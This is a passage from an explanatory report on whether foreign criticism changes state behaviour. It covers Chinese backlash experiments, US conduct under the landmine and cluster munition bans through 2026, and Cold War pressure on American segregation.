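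The strongest case of changed behaviour concerns the death penalty. In 2007 the Supreme People's Court resumed final review of all death sentences, after leaving much of it to provincial courts since the early 1980s. The number of executions is a state secret, but the Dui Hua Foundation, which Kamm founded, estimates that executions fell from about 12,000 in 2002 to 2,400 in 2013. Foreign governments had criticised China's use of the death penalty for years, and Beijing was about to host the 2008 Olympics. But the reform also gave the central authorities more control over provincial judges, and Chinese lawyers and newspapers were demanding it after a series of wrongful convictions. In 2005, for example, a woman turned up alive after her husband had spent eleven years in prison for murdering her. Foreign criticism probably helped the reformers, though they had a strong case without it.

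The end of "re-education through labour" in 2013 followed a similar course. UN bodies had long condemned this system, which let police detain people for years without trial. It ended after a public outcry in China over a mother whom police had sent to a camp for demanding harsher sentences for the men who had abducted her daughter.

Roth argues that these visible results understate the pressure, because a government indifferent to criticism would not lobby so hard against a two-clause motion or punish so many critics. He also points to changes in Xinjiang, where officials first denied that the detention centres existed, then called them vocational schools, and in 2019 announced that the trainees had "graduated". Some detainees did go home, and some Uyghurs have since been able to travel abroad.

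This is good evidence that Beijing cares about its reputation, but weaker evidence that this concern has improved its conduct, because China has usually found it easier to stop the criticism than the abuse. Roth himself says that the authorities moved other detainees into prisons or forced labour. The *Financial Times* estimated in May 2026 that the region's detention facilities could hold about 627,000 people, and Chinese Human Rights Defenders puts the average sentence for the Uyghurs and Kazakhs in its records at 15 years.

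Roth concludes that advocates should keep up the pressure until that calculation changes. Wachman is less sure that more of the same pressure would help. He warns that officials who oppose reform can use its foreign origin against colleagues who support it.

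## When foreign criticism strengthens the government it criticises

In the last step of the boomerang, people inside the target state learn that outsiders share their complaint, and more of them take it up. Wachman points out that this step assumes citizens will hear the foreign critics and respond by demanding reform. Citizens may instead side with their government. In such a backlash, foreign criticism increases support for the government or policy it targets.

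In March 2008, after Chinese security forces put down riots in Tibet, Western governments condemned the repression, and the leaders of France and Germany suggested they might skip the opening of the Beijing Olympics. Many Chinese people protested against the West, boycotting French businesses and marching outside embassies. In *Hostile Forces* (2022), the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones examined when foreign criticism causes such a backlash in China and how the Communist Party uses it.

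### Why people take their government's side

People want an accurate picture of their country, but many also draw self-esteem from belonging to it. If criticism feels like an attack on the nation, they look for counterarguments and may end up with a higher opinion of its record than before. Gruffydd-Jones recalls coming home from graduate school in America liking British food more, after friends there had kept insulting it.

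On this theory, the reaction depends on how hostile the criticism looks. It looks most hostile when it comes from a geopolitical rival, touches on territory the state fears losing, or repeats general charges without new facts about victims. A government can try to make foreign calls for limits on AI look hostile by presenting them as a rival's plot to slow the country down. Jack Snyder (2019) adds in *Backlash against human rights shaming* that outsiders who seem to condemn local customs are likely to provoke anger and resistance.

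Foreign criticism is also unlikely to strengthen a government unless people see their rulers and their country as one. China's Communist Party has taught this for decades, but the Qing dynasty, which many Chinese regarded as foreign, could not have done so convincingly. When Western missionaries campaigned against footbinding in the late nineteenth century, the dynasty barely resisted. Chinese reformers took up the cause to strengthen the nation, and the practice died out within about fifty years, despite widespread hatred of foreigners.

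Publicising foreign criticism is risky for a government because it also tells people what the government has done. In 1990 Morocco ran advertisements denouncing an Amnesty International report and so spread news of the abuses in it. A government that controls the press can reduce this risk by printing the criticism that looks hostile and hiding the rest.

### What the People's Daily printed

To see whether China does this, Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign human rights pressure on the country between 1979 and 2011 and searched for each in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. It had covered 228 of them, or 17 per cent.

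| Kind of criticism | How often the paper covered it |
|---|---|
| Of a well-known policy, such as the one-child policy | Almost 4 times as often as criticism of a specific abuse |
| General, such as a statement of concern about human rights in China | More than twice as often as criticism of a specific abuse |
| About Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong or another territorial issue | Almost twice as often as other criticism |
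| From Western countries other than the United States | Less than half as often as American criticism |
| From the United States, in the 28 days after a major incident between the two countries | More than 5 times as often as usual |
| From the United States, in the 28 days after Chinese leaders visited it | Little more than a third as often as usual |

The newspaper almost never mentioned criticism from non-Western countries. In 2009, when Turkish ministers called the crackdown on Uyghurs genocide, Chinese state media focused on American and French press coverage. The censors also seem to have worried about new facts. In the week after the Tiananmen massacre, foreign criticism was about a sixth as likely to appear as at other times.

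Editors may simply have printed what readers enjoy, since a quarrel with America is more exciting than a UN report. Gruffydd-Jones tries to allow for this by controlling for whether the *New York Times* covered each item. Commercial motives also make it hard to explain why Chinese state media ignored Human Rights Watch's annual reports for years, then began attacking them prominently around 2012, when few readers would otherwise have heard of them. By then the Arab Spring had convinced the party that such groups were dangerous. This is good evidence that officials expected some criticism to help them. But they left out 83 per cent of the items, so they evidently didn't expect most criticism to help.

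The party also publicises racial discrimination in the United States. Gruffydd-Jones (2025) argues in *Call Me by Your Name* that this may have an unintended effect, because it draws attention to human rights norms that Chinese censors normally hide.

### Experiments on women's rights

In early 2016 Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users. Some of them first read a two-sentence report in which a spokeswoman for either the United States or the African Union criticised women's rights in China. Those who read the American version were 6.6 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to say that women's rights in China were not good enough. By comparison, women were about 12 points more likely than men to say this. Readers of the American version were also 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition to improve women's rights. Criticism from the African Union, a neutral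 critic, neither reduced nor increased support for improving them.

A more realistic experiment in 2018, with 1,211 people, used a story written like a state news report about the authorities closing a fictional women's rights centre. Adding American criticism to the story made readers 9.5 points less willing to "like" an activist group's post calling for the centre to reopen. It also made them 12.4 points less likely to choose a women's group to receive a donation. The effect was larger if the centre had "Tibet" in its name. News of the closure without the American criticism slightly increased concern about women's rights, which suggests that the source of the criticism put people off.

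When the American speaker blamed China's leaders rather than its people, the backlash disappeared in both experiments. Foreign governments could easily adopt this wording, but Chinese newspapers rarely print attacks on top leaders, so few people in China would read it.

The backlash was strongest among patriotic people who were also liberal, urban and well educated. This is a bad sign for the boomerang pattern, because a women's group would most hope to recruit these people.

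Interviews with 170 people in an eastern Chinese city suggest that backlash is weaker when people already know about the problem. Those who heard American criticism of China over women's rights or the use of ivory in medicine often called it an attack on the country. But most people accepted criticism from either Washington or the UN about air pollution, which they could see for themselves.

### Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama

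Participants in experiments have to read something and answer questions straight afterwards. A coincidence in July 2011 allowed Gruffydd-Jones to study a real event instead. The polling organisation Asian Barometer was in the middle of interviewing 3,473 adults across most of China when the White House announced, at a day's notice, that President Obama would meet the Dalai Lama. Chinese newspapers reported the meeting on 17 July and called it an attempt to split the country.

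The survey asked people to rate how democratic China was on a scale from 1 to 10. Among the 1,539 people interviewed in the five days before or after the news, the average rating rose from 6.64 to 7.2. People with above-average national pride became 11.4 percentage points more likely to place China on the democratic half of the scale. Among those who preferred democracy to other systems, the share who thought China undemocratic fell from about 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

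Respondents did not become more reluctant to answer sensitive questions, so fear is an unlikely explanation. Their ratings of Japan and India also did not change, which suggests that the two groups were otherwise similar. The effect of the meeting is harder to separate from that of the propaganda about it, which included glowing front-page coverage of Tibet's development. Gruffydd-Jones replies that equally flattering news on other days that month had little effect. Whatever the cause, ratings returned to normal within four or five days.

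### Friends and rivals

*The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Terman, 2023) offers an explanation for why so much criticism comes from the critics least likely to succeed. It uses data from many countries, survey experiments and case studies to argue that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between the criticising government and its target. According to UChicago News, Rochelle Terman had found shaming often counterproductive while working for a group concerned with women in Muslim-majority countries.

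Shaming is most common where it is least likely to work, according to the podcast interview *Why Shaming Other Countries Often Backfires, with Rochelle Terman*. A government rarely criticises a friend, because doing so puts a useful relationship at risk. But the friend values the relationship too, so it has more to lose from the criticism than a rival would. Criticising a rival carries little risk, and may be worth doing just to damage the rival's standing. The rival's leaders can dismiss the criticism as malice and win support at home by defying it.

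*Beyond the Backlash*, Cronin-Furman's (2025) review of the book, emphasises the book's claim that shaming may have little to do with wanting to improve the target's conduct. If so, the overall failure rate of shaming makes sincere campaigns look less effective than they are, because some critics weren't trying to change anything.

Terman's argument is discouraging for campaigns against great powers, because the critics Washington would find hardest to dismiss are the allies it can most easily punish. The Soviet Union is a partial exception, since it freed prisoners at the request of its main rival, the United States, which could offer arms agreements and trade.

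### Whether Americans react the same way

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) asked national samples of Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25 per cent. They varied how far the government kept its promise, whether foreign countries criticised it and how the government replied. Foreign criticism increased support for keeping the promise rather than provoking a backlash. The effect was largest when the government had made some progress but fallen short, and small when it had done nothing or complied in full.

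Democrats and independents were more receptive than Republicans. Earlier studies of human rights, including one by Terman and Erik Voeten, had found that criticism from allies works better, but in this study allies were not significantly more persuasive than other countries. An apology from the government greatly reduced the effect of the criticism, while defiance did little to reduce it. In the Chinese experiment of 2018, by contrast, adding a party statement that America was using human rights to threaten China's stability cut support for the activists' post by a further 8.2 points.

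Other evidence from the United States is more mixed. During Donald Trump's presidency, Gruffydd-Jones and a co-author showed Americans an international organisation's criticism of their criminal justice system. The criticism made readers, especially Republicans, more willing to support reform, but it also made Republicans much more positive about the country as a whole. In another study that Gruffydd-Jones cites, Americans who were told about international legal investigations into their country became less supportive of international law.

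Americans therefore don't react as the Chinese public does on the issue under criticism, though some do defend their country or turn against the critic. Nationality may not fully explain the difference. Climate policy already divided Americans by party, so many were ready to agree with foreign critics. A fair comparison would test how both publics react to the same kind of criticism.

A small British experiment also suggests that reactions to foreign criticism depend on which party people support. In April 2020 Gruffydd-Jones told half of 418 people that foreign politicians had criticised their government's response to the coronavirus. This half rated the response 48.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 57.3 for the other half. But among people who had voted for the governing Conservatives, the criticism raised the share planning to do so again from 82 to 98 per cent. This result is tentative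 because only 75 respondents had voted Conservative. If it holds, foreign criticism of a democracy may persuade opposition voters while making the government's own voters more loyal.

### Who hears the criticism

Most of these experiments gave people criticism they had not asked to read. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) first asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about American criticism of their government's early handling of COVID-19. Less nationalist people were more likely to choose it, and reading it had little effect on them. The backlash occurred among those who would have avoided the story. Reading it made them more positive about their government and country in general, but hardly more satisfied with the government's handling of the virus. This resembles the Republican reaction to criticism of American justice.

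This finding means the Chinese government has a great deal of control over whether a backlash happens. It can put the criticism on the front page, where people who will resent it will see it, or censor it so that it reaches mainly those who go looking for it, who in this experiment didn't turn against the government either. In India, by contrast, the public also hears opposition parties openly attack the government's record, and studies that Gruffydd-Jones cites found that foreign criticism made people there more concerned about human rights.

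Surveys in China also leave out the subjects that matter most to human rights campaigners. Gruffydd-Jones studied women's rights because questions about torture or political prisoners could have put respondents in danger. People might react differently to a detailed account of police violence. The online samples were richer and more urban than the country, and some respondents may have shown loyalty rather than given their real opinion. But in the 2018 experiment, more than two-thirds of those who read about the closure without American criticism "liked" the activists' post, so fear did not stop most of them from taking the activists' side.

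Foreign critics can also influence a government by routes other than public opinion. In March 2015 Chinese police detained five feminists who were planning a protest against sexual harassment. Foreign governments and the UN campaigned for their release, while Chinese state media said almost nothing until the final days. The authorities freed the women on bail after 37 days. Gruffydd-Jones thinks leaders found it easier to give way because they had not rallied the public behind the arrests.

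Leaders can also defy foreign pressure in public and give way later. In 2014 President Obama warned Uganda against a law under which gay people could be imprisoned for life. President Yoweri Museveni signed it, and his spokesman said this would "demonstrate Uganda's independence". Museveni's popularity rose. Later that year, shortly before he was due to meet Obama, Museveni played down the law's importance and a court annulled it. Defiance was risky for Museveni because Uganda needed American aid. The leaders of a great power can gain popularity in the same way with much less risk.

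## What the United States did under landmine and cluster bomb bans it never joined

Besides criticising the governments that used landmines and cluster bombs, campaigners persuaded most of the world's governments to ban the weapons by treaty. They hoped the bans would make the weapons too disreputable for even non-member countries to use. The United States joined neither treaty, but for about twenty years it behaved in some ways as if it had. In 2023 and 2024, however, it sent both kinds of weapon to Ukraine.

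An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans the production, use, storage and transfer of these mines, but does not cover mines meant for vehicles (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons in much the same way, and had 112 parties by April 2026, according to its secretariat (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

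### How the bans came about without Washington

A Washington veterans' group was one of the six organisations that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. That October Congress passed a one-year ban on exporting antipersonnel mines, sponsored by Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, and then kept extending it. Other governments followed with export bans. Congress acted five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot be the reason the United States stopped exporting mines.

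Governments first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose members decide by consensus. When CCW talks produced only partial limits in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, where no single country could block it. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Norway used the same method for cluster munitions a decade later, and 94 states signed that treaty in Oslo in December 2008. Leaving the CCW removed the great powers' veto but also made it easier for them to stay out. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

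The United States took part in the last round of the mine talks, in September 1997, and asked for exceptions. It wanted to keep its mines in Korea, where the Pentagon said they would slow a North Korean attack on Seoul. It also wanted to keep the antipersonnel mines it packed with antitank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the antitank mines. The other governments refused. Critics of the Korean argument pointed out that South Korea, which was not joining either, had its own minefields along the border. Fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the 1991 Gulf War, had already told President Clinton that the country could responsibly give up antipersonnel mines.

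The United States did not attend the cluster munition talks. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the official reasons. One cluster shell can hit many targets, and these weapons supplied up to half of the artillery and rocket fire in some army and marine units. Officials also argued that without them armies would fire heavier barrages and destroy more. In *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, the Heritage Foundation adds that responsible use of cluster munitions is lawful and favors an agreement within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

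### What the United States did from 1992

Presidents have rewritten the policy on antipersonnel mines again and again.

| Year | President | Where American forces could use antipersonnel mines | Aim of joining the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Clinton | Only in Korea after 2003, except for those packed with antitank mines | Yes, by 2006 if replacements were ready |
| 2004 | Bush | Anywhere, but only self-destructing mines after 2010 | No |
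| 2014 | Obama | Only in Korea | Yes, with no date |
| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere, if self-destructing | No |
| 2022 | Biden | Only in Korea | Yes, with no date |
| 2025 | Trump | Anywhere, if self-destructing | No |

The treaty was in place throughout, so it cannot explain these swings. The president's party explains them much better. Even the Obama policy, which also stopped production, came only after what Just Security called an "agonizing five-year wait" for a review to finish.

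American forces' conduct in the field changed far less than the written policy. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they last made substantial use of mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and then used a single antipersonnel mine in Afghanistan in 2002. The next table covers both weapons up to the start of 2023. Much of it comes from *United States*, a country profile by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. The Monitor is the research arm of the campaigns for the two bans, so it has no reason to favor the United States.

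| Up to 2023 | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Last use | One mine in 2002 | Invasion of Iraq in 2003, then one attack in Yemen in 2009 |
| Last production | 1997 | Last funds for American forces in 2007; production for foreign buyers until 2016 |
| Exports | None after 1992 | Tight legal limits from 2009; deliveries to Saudi Arabia suspended in 2016 |
| Stockpile | About 3 million | Size secret, but including "hundreds of thousands" of one type of artillery shell |

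American forces used cluster munitions on a very large scale before they stopped. In the first three weeks of the Iraq war, American and British forces used almost 13,000, containing about two million submunitions.

The Pentagon wrote its first major policy on cluster munitions on 19 June 2008, twenty days after other governments had agreed the text of the ban. The policy called them "legitimate weapons with clear military utility", but required any used after 2018 to leave less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, and allowed no waivers. The timing suggests that the Pentagon was partly responding to the treaty. That December the army stopped buying a cluster warhead for its guided rockets because up to 5 per cent of the submunitions failed to explode.

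In November 2017, a year before its deadline to stop using old cluster bombs, the Pentagon dropped the deadline. Its new policy let commanders keep using them in extreme situations until enough better ones were available, but set no date for that. In 2004, Bush had similarly abandoned Clinton's promise to join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006. Each promise required little when it was made, and a later administration withdrew it.

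### How a treaty can influence a country outside it

Stigma is the influence that campaigners talk about most. As more governments treat a weapon as indecent, using it becomes more embarrassing, even for governments that never promised to give it up. Amnesty International USA wrote in 2020 that the United States had "functionally adhered" to several provisions of the Mine Ban Treaty, though not to the ban on use. Stigma is a form of moral leverage, but embarrassment is hard to observe, so there is better evidence for the other routes of influence.

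Most NATO members were bound by the cluster munition ban, and their soldiers fought beside Americans who were not. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, quoted by Common Dreams (2009), said that Washington should not put its allies in that position and called for a NATO-wide policy against using the weapon in joint operations. Leaked cables described by New Kontinent show that American diplomats had lobbied other governments about joint operations while the treaty was being written. The final text lets members take part in operations with countries that have not joined, which removed much of the difficulty. The lobbying is good evidence that Washington expected the treaty to affect the United States, and it also shows that a great power can weaken a treaty without signing it.

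**Weapons on allies' soil.** In 2010, the year the convention took effect, the United States removed its cluster munitions from bases in Norway and Britain, both of which had joined. This is probably the clearest change the convention caused, because there was little other reason to move the weapons then, but it changed only their location. Diplomatic cables indicated that American stocks might remain in Germany, Italy and Spain, which were also members.

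Several countries treat financing a cluster bomb manufacturer as a breach of the ban, and campaigners published lists of the banks and funds that still did so. Norway's state pension fund dropped Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, in 2009. Textron didn't announce that it would stop making them until August 2016, when it told investors that the political environment had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The White House had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia a few months earlier, after evidence that the bombs had harmed civilians in Yemen. Losing customers therefore looks like a more important cause than losing investors, though the company may not have wanted to admit that divestment hurt.

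Since 2009 Congress has used annual spending laws to prohibit the transfer of cluster munitions unless no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions fail to explode and the buyer agrees not to use them where civilians are known to be present. The 1 per cent limit had been a Pentagon target. The laws made it binding on exports, and it has survived changes in party control. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, bills by Leahy and Senator Dianne Feinstein encouraged the country to join the convention, but none passed.

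### Compliance, or little need for the weapons

On a favourable reading, the treaties restrained the United States even though it never signed them. American forces fought in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria for two decades but hardly used landmines or cluster bombs after 2003. They did not use mines between 2004 and 2014, although presidential policy would have let them use self-destructing ones anywhere.

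The rival explanation for American restraint is that US forces had little use for these weapons. Mines mostly help an army hold ground against an advancing enemy, and American forces were usually advancing or patrolling. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the Pentagon had no record of enemy casualties from the roughly 118,000 mines that American forces laid in the 1991 Gulf War. Some commanders had been reluctant to use them because the mines got in the way of their own troops. Cluster munitions work best against troops and vehicles spread over open ground, but after 2003 American forces mostly faced small groups of insurgents living among civilians.

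The army's spending on replacements weakens the rival explanation that it simply had no use for cluster rockets. It bought a new type of rocket warhead to do the job of the cluster version, and planned to buy about 5,000 more in 2024. But concern for civilians may not have been the only motive, since unexploded submunitions had also killed American soldiers in 1991.

The U.S. stockpiles fit the rival explanation better. The Mine Ban Treaty gives members four years to destroy their mines, and the cluster munition convention normally gives them eight years to destroy their cluster munitions. The United States kept millions of mines and a large arsenal of cluster shells. It avoided using them but kept the option to do so, which is a much weaker commitment than the treaties require.

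The two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour up to 2022, so we cannot tell from those years which is right. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to the kind of war these weapons were designed for, with long fixed fronts, attacks by massed infantry and a severe shortage of ordinary shells.

### The transfers to Ukraine

Ukraine asked for American cluster munitions in the second half of 2022. On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration agreed to send cluster artillery shells. It said that Ukraine was running short of ordinary ammunition and that the cluster shells would fill the gap until American factories could make enough.

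Officials put the failure rate of the shells at under 2.35 per cent, a figure still more than twice the limit in the export law. Mine clearance specialists often report rates of 10 to 30 per cent for cluster munitions in general. The administration therefore relied on a section of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets the president provide aid regardless of other laws if it is "important to the security interests of the United States". It used this power repeatedly. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) reports at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024, all in undisclosed quantities. They included missiles that the administration approved in secret.

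On 13 July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against banning cluster munition transfers to Ukraine. In June 2016 it had rejected a proposal to stop transfers to Saudi Arabia by only 216 to 204. The weapon and the treaty were the same in both years, but far more members sympathised with Ukraine than with the Saudi campaign in Yemen.

Most allies did not object when the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service lists Spain as an opponent, while Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan, all bound by the Convention on Cluster Munitions, either supported the decision or did not criticise it. German journalists later reported that some of the shells had passed through an American depot in Germany. Stigma depends on other governments being willing to express disapproval, and these governments wanted Ukraine to have ammunition more than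 they wanted to defend the ban.

The United States also sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in November 2024. Biden's policy of June 2022 had ruled out such transfers, and the United States had exported no antipersonnel mines for 32 years. Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defence, gave a purely military reason, saying that Russia was now leading its attacks with soldiers on foot and Ukraine needed mines to slow them, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024). Abramson reports a further transfer in December. Ukraine belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, so the United States was helping a member to break it.

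These decisions support the rival explanation. Once the weapons became useful, the administration found legal ways to send them, even though the president had said he wanted to join the mine treaty. The treaties may still have had some effect. The United States took months to agree to Ukraine's request for cluster munitions, and first obtained written assurances that Ukraine would not fire them into towns. It also sent only mines that stop working after a limited time. The delay is weak evidence, because the administration took just as long over tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft, which no treaty banned. The assurances are somewhat better evidence, since officials had to explain these weapons to the public in a way they never had to explain ordinary shells.

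The transfers to Ukraine also don't settle whether the treaties restrain the United States from using these weapons itself, because giving a weapon to a country that is defending its own territory is easier to justify than using it. American forces used neither weapon in Ukraine. The treaties probably made it politically harder for Washington to use or supply mines and cluster munitions, enough to change its decisions when the military benefit was small but not when it was large.

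### Policy and use since 2025

The second Trump administration has removed most of the limits on mines that Biden had restored. In a memorandum of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, announced that the president had cancelled Biden's 2022 policy. Regional commanders may now approve the use of self-destructing mines anywhere in the world, in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances. The armed forces may destroy stored mines only if they are unsafe or no longer work. *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, puts the stockpile at about three million antipersonnel mines.

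The memorandum keeps one long-standing restriction. American forces may not use mines that stay active indefinitely, and every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days. This limit has lasted under presidents of both parties since Bush, and in some respects it is stricter than the CCW's rules on mines, which the United States has accepted. But Washington preferred this technical solution to the ban, so the limit provides little evidence of the Mine Ban Treaty's influence.

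In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs showed American antitank mines scattered in a residential area near the city of Shiraz. Four munitions experts identified the mines for the Washington Post. Its report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said this was apparently the first American use of mines in more than two decades. The United States was the only party to the war known to have the system that drops them. Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, though CBS could not verify the images itself. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover antitank mines. The system usually also drops antipersonnel mines, but TRT World noted that none were visible in the pictures. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the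 Pentagon whether it had used any and what its current policy was.

The United States is also acquiring cluster munitions again. In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract with an Israeli state-owned company for new artillery shells. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) called the reported purchase, worth $210 million, a retreat from global norms that had reduced harm to civilians. Mines Action Canada's summary of the 2026 Cluster Munition Monitor says the researchers also found evidence that the United States intends to make such weapons itself. One of the Monitor's researchers told The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) that it could not confirm allegations that American or Israeli forces had used them in Iran.

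On 6 August 2026 the State Department told Congress it was ready to let Türkiye transfer American-designed cluster munitions to Ukraine. The deal covers 47,000 artillery shells, 2,524 rockets and 70 missiles, which contain more than ten million submunitions. The US Army had stopped using the shells in 1994. Congress could block the transfer only by passing a joint resolution within 15 days, according to Komersant's *Ukraine is purchasing missiles and other U.S. weapons from Turkey* (2026). The deadline fell while both chambers were in recess, the House until 31 August and the Senate until 14 September.

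### The members that left

Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, on 6 March 2025. Its defence minister had told parliament that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Forty-seven countries condemned the decision, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*, but Lithuania did not reverse it.

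Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then completed their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Ukraine has not left, but it says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not allow. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the Landmine Monitor found Ukraine using mines, as Russia has done on a large scale. Overton's *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (2026) reports that Finland now plans to acquire a million landmines.

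All five departing governments blamed the threat from Russia, which borders each of their countries. American conduct may have made leaving easier, since a government is less afraid of criticism from US allies when the United States has just supplied the weapon. The first four announced their plans in March 2025, four months after the American decision on mines. But Russia's invasion was reason enough to leave, and no public evidence shows that the American transfers changed any government's mind.

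The departures suggest a weakness in any ban that great powers do not join. Members that border a hostile power still using the weapon give up the most by complying, while distant members give up almost nothing. Geography alone does not explain who leaves, however, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties.

The bans have held much better among the remaining members. The Mine Ban Treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined it recently. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the convention since governments adopted it in 2008. Some of this restraint may have been easy, since many members never owned the weapons or have not fought a major war. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are outside the convention, used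 cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026.

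## Cases where foreign pressure changed American practice

The landmine and cluster munition treaties did little to restrain the US government once it wanted the weapons. Foreign pressure had a clearer effect on racial segregation in the early Cold War, the CIA's secret prisons after 2001, and the drugs that American states use to execute prisoners.

### Segregation as a foreign policy problem

After the Second World War, the United States urged people in Asia, Africa and Latin America to prefer its form of government to the Soviet one, while its southern states kept Black citizens out of white schools and often away from the polls. The legal historian Mary Dudziak found State Department files full of embassy reports on how foreigners saw this. Her paper *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988) quotes the Moscow embassy's judgement in 1949 that race was one of the main Soviet propaganda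 themes about America.

Criticism from friendly countries was harder to dismiss. In 1950 a Dutch official told an American diplomat that race was the one extremely effective theme opponents of American policy had in Europe, and that it worked even better in Asia. Foreign visitors also faced segregation. In November 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused to lodge Haiti's agriculture minister with the other guests at a conference because he was Black. He left, and Haiti's ambassador warned that his government might decline such invitations in future.

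The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading Black civil rights organisation, tried to use this attention. On 23 October 1947 it presented the United Nations with *An Appeal to the World*, a petition written mainly by the scholar W.E.B. Du Bois. The petition was an attempt to use the boomerang pattern from inside a great power, and it failed at the UN. According to the ACLU's *W.E.B. Du Bois’s Historic U.N. Petition Continues to Inspire Human Rights Advocacy*, the official who received it replied that the Commission on Human Rights had "no power" to act. Eleanor Roosevelt, who was both an NAACP board member and an American delegate, refused to introduce it. The Soviet Union proposed an investigation, but the Commission rejected the proposal that December.

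Attorney General Tom Clark said the petition had humiliated him and announced that he would strengthen his department's civil rights section. Six days after the presentation, a committee appointed by President Truman published a report calling for federal action, partly to protect the country's reputation. According to the editors' notes to *Eleanor Roosevelt to Walter White* (1947), this report immediately overshadowed the petition. Truman had decided to set up the committee a year earlier, so Du Bois cannot have prompted it.

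The influence of foreign opinion is clearest in court filings. From 1948 the Justice Department submitted briefs supporting Black plaintiffs in cases about housing, railway dining cars and universities, and cited the harm to foreign relations. It did so again in December 1952 in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the challenge to segregated public schools. Dudziak (2004) notes in *Brown as a Cold War Case* that foreign relations was the only reason the department gave for taking part. Its brief quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination "a source of constant embarrassment". On 17 May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional. Within an hour the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, was sending the news to Eastern Europe.

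This is good evidence about the executive branch but weak evidence about the justices. Their opinion does not mention the Cold War, and Dudziak does not claim that it decided their votes. Lawyers also write briefs to persuade, so the department may simply have picked the argument it thought would work best in 1952.

Concern about foreign opinion may have helped persuade President Eisenhower to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, after the governor and then a mob had kept nine Black pupils out of a school there. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the attorney general by telephone that the situation was "ruining our foreign policy", a private remark that is harder to dismiss than a public statement. Eisenhower sent the troops that day and said on television that the country's enemies were gloating. But local people were also defying a federal court order, which gave him a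 strong reason to act regardless of foreign opinion.

### Who deserves the credit for desegregation

Many historians give most of the credit to the domestic movement. The NAACP had been suing over segregated education since the 1930s, and Black Americans who had moved north could vote in states that decided presidential elections. In November 1947 Truman's adviser Clark Clifford urged him to go as far as he could on minority rights to win those votes. Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces during the 1948 campaign, after the labour leader A. Philip Randolph called for civil disobedience over military segregation.

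The sociologist Doug McAdam defends the Cold War explanation by comparing Franklin Roosevelt with Truman. According to Levine's summary in *Was the Civil Rights Movement Successful Because of the Cold War?*, Roosevelt was powerful, fairly liberal on race and popular with northern Black voters, yet did almost nothing for civil rights. Truman held more ambiguous views and ran greater political risks, but did much more. The comparison is suggestive, but other things had changed besides the Cold War. Black veterans had come home to a wave of lynchings, and their votes mattered more in a close election. Dudziak herself calls foreign policy one critical factor among others.

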